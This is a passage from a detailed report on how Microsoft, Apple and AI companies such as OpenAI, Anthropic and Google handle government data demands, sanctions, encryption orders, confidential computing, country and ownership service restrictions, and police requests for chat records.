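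The court struck down the second arrangement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. This time it examined Section 702 and found that it did not limit surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary. Privacy Shield had created an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle Europeans' complaints, but this official could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. The decision led Ireland's regulator to fine Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion in 2023 for continuing to transfer data under standard contracts.

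President Biden answered the court's objections in October 2022 with an executive order that limits surveillance to what is "necessary and proportionate". The order also set up a Data Protection Review Court, a panel that sits outside the ordinary courts and makes decisions that bind the agencies. The Commission approved the current arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, on that basis in July 2023.

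Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision approving the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The court refused on 3 September 2025, finding the US review panel independent enough. But it assessed US law as of July 2023, before President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. Their removal left the board, which is supposed to check how the intelligence agencies apply Biden's order, without a quorum. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025.

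According to Irion, the framework still allowed commercial transfers in March 2026 and Biden's order was still in force. She suspects that the agencies may no longer respect the arrangement but offers no evidence of a violation, though secrecy would probably hide one. If the Court of Justice annulled the framework, Microsoft's obvious response would be to keep more European data in Europe, where it already stores and processes most of that data. This would satisfy the rules on transfers, but a US warrant could still reach the data, because the CLOUD Act's reach depends on who controls the data, not where it is stored.

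### The April 2025 pledges and the testimony to the French Senate

On 30 April 2025, four weeks after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Microsoft published its European Digital Commitments. It promised to increase its European data centre capacity by 40 percent in two years and to put its data centre operations there under a board made up only of European nationals. It also pledged to contest any government order to "suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe" by every available legal means, including in court. Microsoft said it would write this pledge into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, where it would bind the American parent as well as its subsidiaries.

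In an older promise, called Defending Your Data, Microsoft commits to challenging any government's demand for the data of a European public body or business when it has a legal basis to do so. It also commits to compensating customers if it discloses their data in violation of EU law. Neither promise covers a private person with a free Outlook account.

Six weeks later, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, under oath. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, the senators asked about data that Microsoft held for UGAP, which buys on behalf of French schools and town halls. They wanted him to guarantee that this data would never go to the US government without the French authorities' explicit agreement. "No, I cannot guarantee that," Carniaux replied, but he added that it had never happened, Paul Kunert reported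 in The Register. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes Microsoft's representatives as saying that the company provides the data if compelled to.

Carniaux described what happens when Microsoft loses a challenge in court. His statement is consistent with the April pledges, because the company promised to contest demands but did not promise to disobey a court. Many commentators nevertheless treated it as a confession that contradicted the pledges.

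In May 2026 a National Assembly inquiry chaired by Latombe repeatedly asked de Bilbao whether Microsoft would have to hand over data once it had exhausted its appeals. She answered that Microsoft contested demands, that it had never disclosed French public-sector data, and that there had been one case involving a private company in three years. She offered to reply in writing. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, took the lack of a yes or no from Microsoft and Amazon to mean yes. Google's representative said plainly that his company complies when a judge orders it to.

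De Bilbao pointed out that Microsoft cannot supply readable files if the customer alone holds the encryption keys. Each customer has to choose this protection. Microsoft's chief technology officer in France said that the option was free, but did not know what share of customers used it.

Microsoft has also promised to keep copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them. Its president, Brad Smith, said in remarks quoted by Fortune that the company would activate these arrangements "if we ever find ourselves losing" a case over a suspension order. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm that specialises in the company, left open whether the commitments were real or for show, and noted that customers find it difficult and expensive to leave Microsoft's cloud once they have adopted it.

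A partner running the code in Switzerland would also need security updates. Microsoft's technology officer told the National Assembly that systems without updates do not stop overnight and that serious risk takes many months to build up. Chatelain cited an estimate by France's cybersecurity agency that attackers exploit a new flaw within five days on average. Both can be right, since not every flaw opens a whole system, but a ministry's e-mail would become riskier to use the longer it went without updates. American export controls can also apply to American software that is already abroad. Washington could therefore threaten the European partners directly, and Microsoft's contracts would not protect them.

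### The International Criminal Court prosecutor's e-mail

On 6 February 2025, President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The first target was the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, a British citizen. The order made it illegal for American companies to provide services to him. The court itself was not under sanctions, but it used Microsoft software.

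Quell (2025) reported in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Associated Press, 15 May) that, according to court staff, Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft did not respond to her request for comment.

Two weeks later Microsoft (2025) said it had been in contact with the court since February, "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". It said it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. Smith repeated this in June and said Microsoft had stayed in contact with the court during the disconnection to keep its services running, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* described the explanation it got from a company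 spokesperson as vague.

In February 2026 Microsoft's British head of corporate affairs, Hugh Milward, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that he did not share members' fears about American services being disrupted. He also said that the ICC, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off Khan's e-mail. Microsoft then asked Parliament to correct this evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. In May de Bilbao went back to the narrower claim that Microsoft had not cut off the court.

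The two versions conflict less than they seem to. Microsoft's statements are about the court as a customer, while the court's staff were talking about Khan's e-mail account. Microsoft probably told the court that it could no longer lawfully serve Khan, and then either Microsoft or the court removed him from the service. Which of them did so matters for Microsoft's reputation, but either way Khan lost his e-mail because of the American sanctions.

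Microsoft does not appear to have challenged the order in court. Two American human rights advocates did, and in July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from punishing them for advising Khan's office. They relied on their right to free speech, an argument that would have been weaker for a company supplying e-mail.

Microsoft later treated other officials of the court differently. It told The New York Times that four of the court's judges kept their work e-mail after the United States blacklisted them in June 2025. This is the best evidence that Microsoft will take some legal risk for a foreign customer. But those accounts belonged to the court, and a blacklisted person who deals with an American company directly is in a weaker position. Google's representative confirmed to the Assemblée nationale that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court whom Washington blacklisted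 in August 2025, could not open a Gmail account even as a private individual. Latombe asked Microsoft to say in writing which of its services Guillou could use.

The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. The US government was then reportedly considering sanctions on the whole court, which could have barred Microsoft from serving it.

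### Nayara Energy and European sanctions in India

In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy because of EU sanctions, although the United States had not sanctioned the company. Nayara runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49 percent of the company. The EU imposed the sanctions on 18 July. Four days later Nayara's employees lost access to their Outlook e-mail and to Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages.

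Neither the United States nor India had blacklisted Nayara. The company sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that European sanctions had no force in India. By 30 July Microsoft had restored the service, and Nayara dropped the case. Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about keeping the service running.

Microsoft's caution had some legal basis, because EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU and Microsoft has large subsidiaries in Ireland. It never publicly explained why it could lawfully restore on 30 July the services it had cut off on 22 July. The lawsuit, the talks with the EU or a second legal review could each explain the reversal. In any case, the cutoff looks like over-compliance, since Microsoft shut off the customer's communications before settling the legal question, which it then did within about a week.

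Unlike Khan, Nayara could also sue in a country where Microsoft has thousands of employees and a growing business, and its case involved sanctions in which Microsoft's home government had no stake. Microsoft faced opposing demands from two host states and could look for an arrangement that both would tolerate.

### Unit 8200 and the recordings on Azure

Microsoft's dispute over Israeli surveillance began with a state customer, Israel's Ministry of Defense, which rents space on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This is a security partnership, though Microsoft calls it an ordinary commercial relationship. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

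According to the report, the system began running in 2022, after the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. By July 2025 it held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data (equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio), mostly in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. Microsoft said that Nadella had not known what the unit planned to store.

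In May 2025, Microsoft said an earlier review had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again. The investigators examined the company's own business records and did not open any of the ministry's files, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*. They found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

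On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry. Microsoft's terms prohibit customers from using its products for mass surveillance of civilians. The ministry's other contracts, including those for cybersecurity, continued.

Microsoft stopped supplying the system, but this had a limited effect for the Palestinians on the recordings because the company could not delete data that was no longer on its servers. The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. In December the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft's part in storing the recordings.

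The case also exposed a conflict between Microsoft's promise not to look at customers' data and its ban on mass surveillance. The promise is a large part of why a foreign ministry would trust Microsoft, but it also means the company can hardly tell whether a customer is recording a whole population. Microsoft had cleared the ministry three months before journalists described the archive, and the ban worked only because people inside the unit and the company talked to reporters.

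Microsoft had more freedom here than in the Dublin or ICC cases because no government had ordered it to store the calls. Israel hosts Microsoft operations but has limited means of punishing the company, and the US government did not publicly demand that the service continue. Keeping the contract unchanged also carried risks, since employees had protested for months and some investors had asked questions. Microsoft enforced its usage policy against a military customer for the benefit of people who had never been its users.

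### What has tested the pledges so far

Microsoft's promise to fight a suspension order has never been tested in court. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), a progress report from April 2026, lists what the company had put in place. Microsoft had written the promise into government contracts, and its all-European board was at work. The German provider Delos Cloud had become a partner for keeping services running in a crisis. Staff living in Europe now had to approve and monitor Microsoft engineers' remote access to systems holding European customers' data. The report mentions no order to suspend services and no lawsuit challenging one.

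The promise did not cover the incidents of 2025. Khan lost one account, which is not a suspension of "cloud operations in Europe", and the sanctions against him predated the promise by almost three months. Nayara is in India and was sanctioned by the EU. A government that wanted to hurt a European institution could blacklist its people one at a time without triggering the clause.

De Bilbao told the French inquiry that the risk of a general shutdown was extremely low or even nonexistent, because it would be suicidal for a company with so much invested in Europe. That is a good reason to think Microsoft would never choose a shutdown, but it gives little indication of whether the US government might order one. A month after she spoke, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from two of its AI models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think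 tank RUSI, cites Microsoft's pledge as an attempt to reassure Europe before such a conflict arose.

The June order points to a gap in Microsoft's contracts, although it was not addressed to Microsoft and did not test them. Microsoft promises to sue promptly, but not to keep the service running while the case is pending, and it describes its continuity arrangements as a response to a court order to suspend services. An export control order can take effect the day it arrives, before any judge has reviewed it. Unless Microsoft defied the order or quickly won a temporary injunction, its customers would lose the service before learning whether the order was lawful.

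## Apple, British demands to read encrypted data, and Chinese control of storage

Microsoft lets customers hold the only keys to their files, and Apple does the same for part of its iCloud storage service. With end-to-end encryption, a user's devices scramble the data, and only those devices have the keys to unscramble it. The company that stores the data cannot read it, so it cannot give a government a readable copy even when ordered to.

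By default, Apple cannot read 15 categories of iCloud data, including passwords and health records. It normally keeps the encryption keys for ten others, including device backups, photos and notes, in its own data centres. Since 2022 users have been able to remove Apple's access to these by turning on Advanced Data Protection, but most have not. Backups are especially useful to investigators because messages that nobody could read in transit often lose that protection once a phone copies them to the cloud.

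Britain and China have each demanded more control over the data Apple stores for its users. Apple took the British government to court, but in China it moved Chinese users' data and the encryption keys into the country.

### The secret British notice

In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave Apple a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Such a notice obliges a company to build and maintain the means to help when it receives a warrant, which can include removing encryption that the company has applied. The notice does not itself authorise surveillance, as Keenan and Basri explain in *The Ticker Tape* (2026). The company may not reveal that the notice exists. It can ask the minister for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears surveillance cases, partly in secret. But it may not delay complying while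 it appeals, according to *U.K. orders Apple to let it spy on users’ encrypted accounts* (2025), The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the Washington Post report that first disclosed the notice on 7 February.

The Post's sources said that Britain wanted to be able to retrieve anything any Apple user worldwide had uploaded. A tribunal document of August 2025 described a similarly broad order. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* quotes its statement that the obligations "apply globally" to all iCloud users, and reports that they covered ordinary iCloud storage as well as Advanced Data Protection. Investigators would still have needed a warrant for particular people or a particular operation, so the notice did not allow bulk collection. The document set out "assumed facts", which let the tribunal hear legal arguments in public without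 the government admitting anything. These are not findings, but they are probably close to the real facts, since it would have been odd to base a trial on very different ones.

Apple had warned Parliament in March 2024 that the law could force it to withdraw security features from Britain. In February 2025 it stopped offering one such feature, Advanced Data Protection, to new British users. It could not switch the feature off remotely for people who already had it. It said these users would have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts, but by 19 November 2026 it had set no deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Apple's messaging and video call services kept their end-to-end encryption.

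The withdrawal gave Britain part of what it wanted. Apple holds the keys to new British users' backups, so it can hand over the backups in response to a warrant, which investigators can send it directly under Britain's CLOUD Act agreement. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that Apple appears to have effectively complied. That is reasonably accurate for British users, except those who had already turned the feature on. But Apple did not meet the original notice's full demand, because withdrawing the feature in Britain gave the Home Office no access to encrypted accounts in France or the United States.

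### American pressure and a second notice

The US government objected soon after the report. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump said the British demand was like things one hears about China. In July 2025 an official in Britain's technology department told the Financial Times that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down".

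On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to American citizens' encrypted data, but she made no promise about anyone else's. In September the Home Office issued a second notice. The Financial Times reported on 1 October that it covered only British users, and two senior British officials told the newspaper that the Trump administration was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw the order. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* points out that nobody outside the case knows whether "British users" means citizens, residents or anyone in the country. An American in London may therefore still be affected.

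Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim on 6 October, with both sides' agreement, because of a "change in circumstances". Keenan suggested in the article that Apple might have decided it was unlikely to defeat a notice limited to Britain. If so, it had changed its mind by July 2026, when it filed a second claim. Apple now argues that the Act does not let ministers regulate what security a company offers its customers, and that the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires.

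The secrecy rules apparently also limited what Apple could tell the US government. Two members of Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, wrote to the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal publicly confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even confirming that the notice existed would damage national security. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), cited newspaper reports attributing the story to Home Office sources and senior officials. They inferred that the government had authorised the briefings, so its adversaries would learn little from official confirmation. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the Home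 Secretary gave evidence that an investigation had identified no government source, but gave no detail of that investigation.

The ruling did not settle whether the notice is lawful, and the notice's contents remain secret. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. After the judgment, a government spokesperson said that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". This is accurate for accounts whose keys Apple holds, but Apple has no such ability for accounts with Advanced Data Protection and would have to redesign the feature to regain it. New users in Britain still cannot turn the feature on.

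### Apple's Chinese data centre

By August 2014, Apple was storing Chinese users' data in China on servers belonging to state-owned China Telecom. Fortune (2014) reported that a source had told Reuters the encryption keys would stay abroad. Google and Microsoft had refused to put servers in mainland China because of concerns about privacy and censorship. While the keys were in the United States, Chinese police who wanted a user's files had to go through the American legal system. They seem to have got no files that way, as Apple received 176 Chinese requests between mid-2013 and mid-2017 and reported handing over no account content.

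New Chinese rules then required a Chinese company to operate cloud services for people in China and to keep their data there. On 28 February 2018 Apple transferred its mainland iCloud accounts to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company that the Guizhou provincial government had set up and funded. According to Arab News' *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears* (2018), a Reuters report, the keys moved to China too, although Apple said it alone would control them and would not answer bulk requests. Apple had lobbied unsuccessfully against the rules, but argued that closing iCloud in China would leave its customers with less privacy and security. The change did not affect accounts registered in Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan, and keys held in China could not unlock anyone else's data.

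Apple's control of the keys protects users only if Apple can refuse to use them. Chinese police can issue a warrant without a court's approval. Amnesty International said at the time that the Cybersecurity Law requires GCBD to assist the authorities and leaves it few, if any, ways to contest a request. Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions* state that GCBD provides the service, may have access to what users store, and may disclose it under applicable law.

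In May 2021 The New York Times published an investigation based on internal Apple documents, court records and interviews with current and former employees. It reported that Chinese state employees physically managed the computers, and that Apple had abandoned the key-storage hardware it used elsewhere, because China would not approve it, and kept the keys in the same data centres as the files. Security experts told the newspaper that this made it nearly impossible for Apple to keep the Chinese government out. Apple replied that it had never compromised its users' security in China. The investigation established that the government could take data covertly, but did not document a case in which it had.

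Apple's answers to formal requests changed after China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. Apple told the newspaper that in the three years before the law, it had provided no account contents to the Chinese authorities and had challenged 42 requests. In the three years after, it said, it had provided contents in nine cases and challenged three requests. Nine cases is few for a country with so many iPhones, but one case can involve many accounts, and Apple's figures might not include demands that the authorities make to GCBD.

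Advanced Data Protection complicates the comparison with Britain. When Apple announced it in 2022, its software chief, Craig Federighi, said the company wanted to offer it everywhere and believed this would include China, according to iMore's *iCloud's new end-to-end encryption feature is coming to China*. The Chinese terms of service now describe the feature, and Apple says it is available everywhere except Britain. If it works in China as the terms describe, users there can keep Apple and GCBD from reading their phone backups, while new users in Britain cannot keep Apple from reading theirs. The Chinese government has not publicly explained why it would allow this. It may see little need to object if few people turn the feature on.

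### Why Apple sued only one of these governments

Despite the court case, Apple responded similarly in Britain and China, accepting weaker protection for local users while trying to keep its product unchanged for everyone else. Similarly, in July 2017 it removed many virtual private network apps, which people use to get around censorship, from its Chinese store but not from its other stores.

China's importance to Apple largely explains why it stayed. Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, brought in about a fifth of Apple's sales in its 2018 financial year. Apple does not publish a British figure, but it is almost certainly much smaller. Chinese factories also assembled nearly all iPhones at the time, so Beijing could have disrupted Apple's sales in every country, which Britain could not. Both the market and the supply chain made a confrontation with China expensive, so it is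 hard to tell how much each mattered to Apple's decision. Apple has since moved a substantial share of iPhone assembly to India without taking iCloud back from GCBD, but this is only weak evidence against the supply-chain explanation, since many of Apple's suppliers are still in China.

The availability of courts, rather than either of these factors, explains why Apple sued in Britain. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, gave a version of this explanation in August 2017, when analysts asked about the removed apps. He said that American law had supported Apple in its 2016 dispute with the FBI, whereas Chinese law clearly required the removals. In Britain, Apple could go to a tribunal that has since ruled against the government twice on secrecy, and it could expect to keep selling phones while it litigated. But it withdrew Advanced Data Protection before the tribunal had heard anything, so the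 prospect of a hearing did not protect British users in the meantime.

While President Biden was still in office, Apple told Britain that it would refuse the demand. The Philadelphia Inquirer could not determine whether Biden's officials had raised any objection, but Apple did not need a promise of American help to resist. Judging by the timing, later help from the Trump administration probably led Britain to narrow its notice. That help apparently ended once Americans were no longer the target. China's demand covered only accounts registered on the mainland, and the United States mounted no comparable campaign for their owners.

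The technical scope of the Chinese and British demands best explains what Apple refused to build. Apple could satisfy the Chinese rules by moving one country's files and their encryption keys, which it had always been able to use. The first British notice, as reported, would have required it to break a promise to users in every country. Apple had told Parliament that Britain should not decide "for citizens of the world" whether they could have end-to-end encryption. The second notice seems to lack that worldwide reach, but Apple is fighting it too, probably because a British lawsuit costs it little and a defeat could encourage other governments to issue similar orders.

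### Private computing for AI models

A storage company can keep a photo without decrypting it, but a hosted AI model normally needs the readable text of a question to produce an answer. Cryptographers have methods for computing on data without decrypting it, but these are far too slow for large models. Most chatbot providers also keep conversations so that users can return to them, and police can request these records.

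Confidential computing narrows this gap by protecting the user's question from the company that runs the server. The server's processor keeps the data it is working on in a sealed part of memory that the company's staff and other software cannot read. It also produces a signed statement identifying the exact software it has loaded. The user's device checks this statement and sends the question only if it recognises the software, encrypting the question so that only that server can open it. The model works on the readable text inside the sealed memory and sends back an encrypted answer.

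Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Its servers delete each request after answering it, and Apple's engineers cannot inspect a running server remotely. Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it, and iPhones send requests only to servers running the published software. Requests pass through an outside relay that hides the user's internet address, which makes it harder to direct a particular person's requests to a compromised server. In 2025, Meta announced a similar system for WhatsApp's AI features, and Google announced one for some of its own AI features.

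These systems are weaker than end-to-end encrypted storage because the readable text exists briefly on the company's server. Users also have to trust the chip's designer. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix extracted secret keys from confidential-computing systems on Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost under $1,000. They did not test Apple's chips, and the attack required physical access to the server. A government can get that access if the data centre is on its territory, and more easily if a state-owned company runs it, as in Guizhou.

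A government could also order the provider to change the software so that it keeps copies. With Apple's design, researchers could in principle spot the new software on the public list, even if the law forbade Apple to explain it. Apple might then withdraw the private version of its service from that country, as it did with Advanced Data Protection in Britain.

AI companies themselves want to read conversations to find people using their models to plan attacks or commit fraud, and a fully private service would hide these users too. A company could run an automated filter inside the sealed area, but once the filter can report what it finds, a government can try to dictate what it looks for. Confidential computing also doesn't stop a provider from cutting someone off, since the provider can close an account without reading the user's questions.

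## Whom AI companies refuse to serve, and whose chats they hand over

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of the countries where people may use their models, and they refuse service everywhere else. US law forbids them to serve some of the excluded countries, and they have chosen not to serve others. The lists do not show which countries are excluded for which reason.

### Countries missing from the lists

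OpenAI publishes no separate list of excluded countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes its exclusions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" without explaining each one. Outsiders can partly work out the reasons by comparing the companies' lists of supported countries with US sanctions law. The table makes this comparison for OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories*, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* and Google's list for the Gemini API, the interface through which customers' own software sends questions to the model.

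| Place | Full US embargo | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, Iran, North Korea | Yes | No | No | No |
| Syria | Ended in 2025 | No | No | No |
| Mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia | No | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | No | Yes |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ethiopia, Sudan | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the exclusions in the first row clearly follow from sanctions. US sanctions on Russia are extensive but do not ban every online service to ordinary Russians, and no American embargo covers China. Beijing blocks ChatGPT and requires public chatbots to register, so American companies would need Chinese approval to open there. Anthropic leaves out more than a dozen countries that OpenAI serves. Some, such as Sudan and Yemen, are at war, which may make it harder to check customers, but Anthropic has not said whether that is the reason.

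Syrians have objected most clearly to their exclusion. *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, pointed out that the US Treasury had lifted the embargo and asked OpenAI to open access. Another thread, *OpenAI availability in Syria*, made the same request. Other users replied that access might also depend on compliance work or infrastructure. That is plausible, since a company has to check banks and export rules before it enters a country, and Syria is a small market. Sanctions can therefore keep a service unavailable long after a government has lifted them.

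The exclusions also affect people outside the listed countries. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company blocks users who pay with a method from an unsupported country, and customers may have trouble logging in while travelling in one.

Until 2024 OpenAI loosely enforced its list of supported countries, and many developers in China could use the API even though China was not on the list. In June 2024 OpenAI e-mailed them to say that it would block traffic from unsupported places starting on 9 July. No new US law required this, and OpenAI said little more than that it did not support those regions. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies quickly offered the developers discounts to switch to their models. Microsoft, which had its own right to sell OpenAI's models, said that its cloud customers in China could keep using them.

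Google's list has a similar gap. It omits Hong Kong, but Google advises people in unlisted places to try Gemini through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) reports that Google said its services are accessible in Hong Kong.

### Anthropic's rule on Chinese-owned companies

In September 2025 Anthropic began to exclude customers by ownership as well as location. It bars organisations if their "ownership structures subject them to control" from places where it does not offer its products. This includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) quotes a comment that no major US AI company had imposed such a formal, public ban before.

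Suppose a payments company in Singapore wants to use Claude, and a group based in Hangzhou, China, owns 70 percent of it. Singapore is on Anthropic's list of supported countries, and neither company is under US sanctions. Anthropic must still refuse, because its own rule bars companies that are more than half owned by companies based in unsupported countries such as China.

Indirect ownership is harder to assess. Suppose the Hangzhou group instead owns 60 percent of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns 80 percent of the Singapore company. Multiplying the stakes gives 48 percent, which is below the limit. But the group controls the holding company, which controls the Singapore company. The US Treasury follows the chain of majority stakes when it applies sanctions to subsidiaries. Anthropic's announcement does not specify a method, but the Singapore company is probably barred,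 because the rule covers control in general and gives majority ownership as one example.

The rule depends on where the parent company has its headquarters, regardless of the nationality of employees or shareholders. A Singaporean engineer at the Hangzhou group's subsidiary loses access even if most of the group's shareholders are American, while a Chinese citizen at a Singaporean bank keeps it.

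The subsidiary would have little legal recourse. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the regional policy part of the contract and require customers to help verify their identity. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the policy, and accepts no liability for the resulting losses. A customer in Singapore would have to take most disputes to an arbitrator in San Francisco, whereas Nayara could sue Microsoft in Delhi.

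Anthropic mainly argues that China can compel its companies, including their foreign subsidiaries, to share data or work with its intelligence services. European critics say much the same about American cloud companies. The argument has some force, since a subsidiary could pass its access on to a military laboratory, but the rule treats a game studio and a drone maker alike. Anthropic also said that these customers might copy its models' abilities and compete with American companies, which is partly a commercial reason. But the rule also cost it sales. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) cites an executive's estimate to the Financial Times that the loss was in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, at a time when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $5 billion.

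Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, wrote in October 2025 that he left in large part because he strongly disagreed with Anthropic's anti-China statements. Anthropic's September announcement had called China an adversarial nation.

The rule, as worded, also covers more companies than the argument for it justifies. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* presents the rule as aimed at American adversaries, but the rule applies to every unsupported region. Read literally, it would bar the Kenyan subsidiary of an Ethiopian bank.

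OpenAI and Google would probably accept the Singapore company. In July 2026 both confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to the Chinese military. That list mainly restricts what the Pentagon buys and does not stop American companies from selling to the listed firms. The sales were legal but alarmed officials in Washington.

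Anthropic's stricter rule has proved hard to enforce. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* summarises another Financial Times investigation from that month. Reportedly, the payments group Ant had given staff Claude accounts through its Singapore entity, and ByteDance, which created TikTok, had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through virtual private networks. Neither practice appears to have broken US or Chinese law, but both violated Anthropic's terms. Anthropic now looks for signs such as a computer's time zone, which is weak evidence on its own because Singapore and Taiwan keep the same time as Beijing.

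Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for violations of all kinds, and reversed about 42,000 of the bans after 398,000 appeals. It does not publish how many bans concerned location or ownership. The US government may eventually impose a similar rule on every American AI company. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes that Anthropic's stock market prospectus warns investors that new laws or orders could stop it from serving customers linked to China.

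### Police requests for chats

OpenAI and Anthropic divide government requests into two main kinds. Content requests are for what a user typed or uploaded and what the model answered, while non-content requests are for details such as a name, e-mail address or payment record. In the United States, the companies require a search warrant or its equivalent for content, but a subpoena can be enough for account details.

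| Company and period | Content requests | Data disclosed | Non-content requests | Data disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 10 | 57 | 43 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 62 | 224 | 146 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | Not given | 620 | Not given |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 7 |

The newest figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* are about eleven times those for the second half of 2024. ChatGPT's user base grew much more slowly, so investigators have probably learned to ask for chats. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, granting 83 percent of content requests and 65 percent of non-content requests. OpenAI also received ten emergency requests, which agencies can make without a court order when someone's life is in danger, and granted one.

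Anthropic reported no requests for the first half of 2025 and the 22 in the table, covering 63 accounts, for the second half. The number may be low partly because Anthropic tells agencies to approach its business customers directly where possible. It also received seven requests to preserve data from 29 accounts. American investigators can make such a request without a judge's approval, and the company must then keep a copy of the data for 90 days while they seek a warrant, even if the user deletes the chat.

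Neither company breaks these figures down by country, so users in Brazil, for example, cannot see how often their government asked for chats or how often it got them. EU law requires separate reports on orders from member states, but only for some services. Google has long published requests by country, but it combines its products, so readers cannot separate requests for Gemini chats from those for e-mail and other data.

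In October 2025, Forbes reported the first publicly known American warrant for ChatGPT records, from a child abuse investigation in Maine. An undercover agent had been chatting with the suspected administrator of several abuse sites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and pasted in some harmless prompts and answers, including a poem about the song "Y.M.C.A." in the style of Donald Trump. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the account that had entered those prompts and to supply its other conversations and payment details. OpenAI provided some data, although the agents identified their suspect mainly from what he had told them about his life. OpenAI's figures show that it had been answering content requests since at least 2024, so this was probably far from the first such warrant.

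### Which law applies, and whether the user hears about it

Under the policy OpenAI introduced in January 2026, how a government can get a user's chats depends on where the user lives. An Irish subsidiary serves users in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), so French police who want a French user's chats normally have to go through the Irish authorities. The American company serves almost everyone else. It may answer a foreign government directly if the demand is binding in that country and consistent with US law and human rights norms. Otherwise the government must use a treaty or an agreement under the CLOUD Act.

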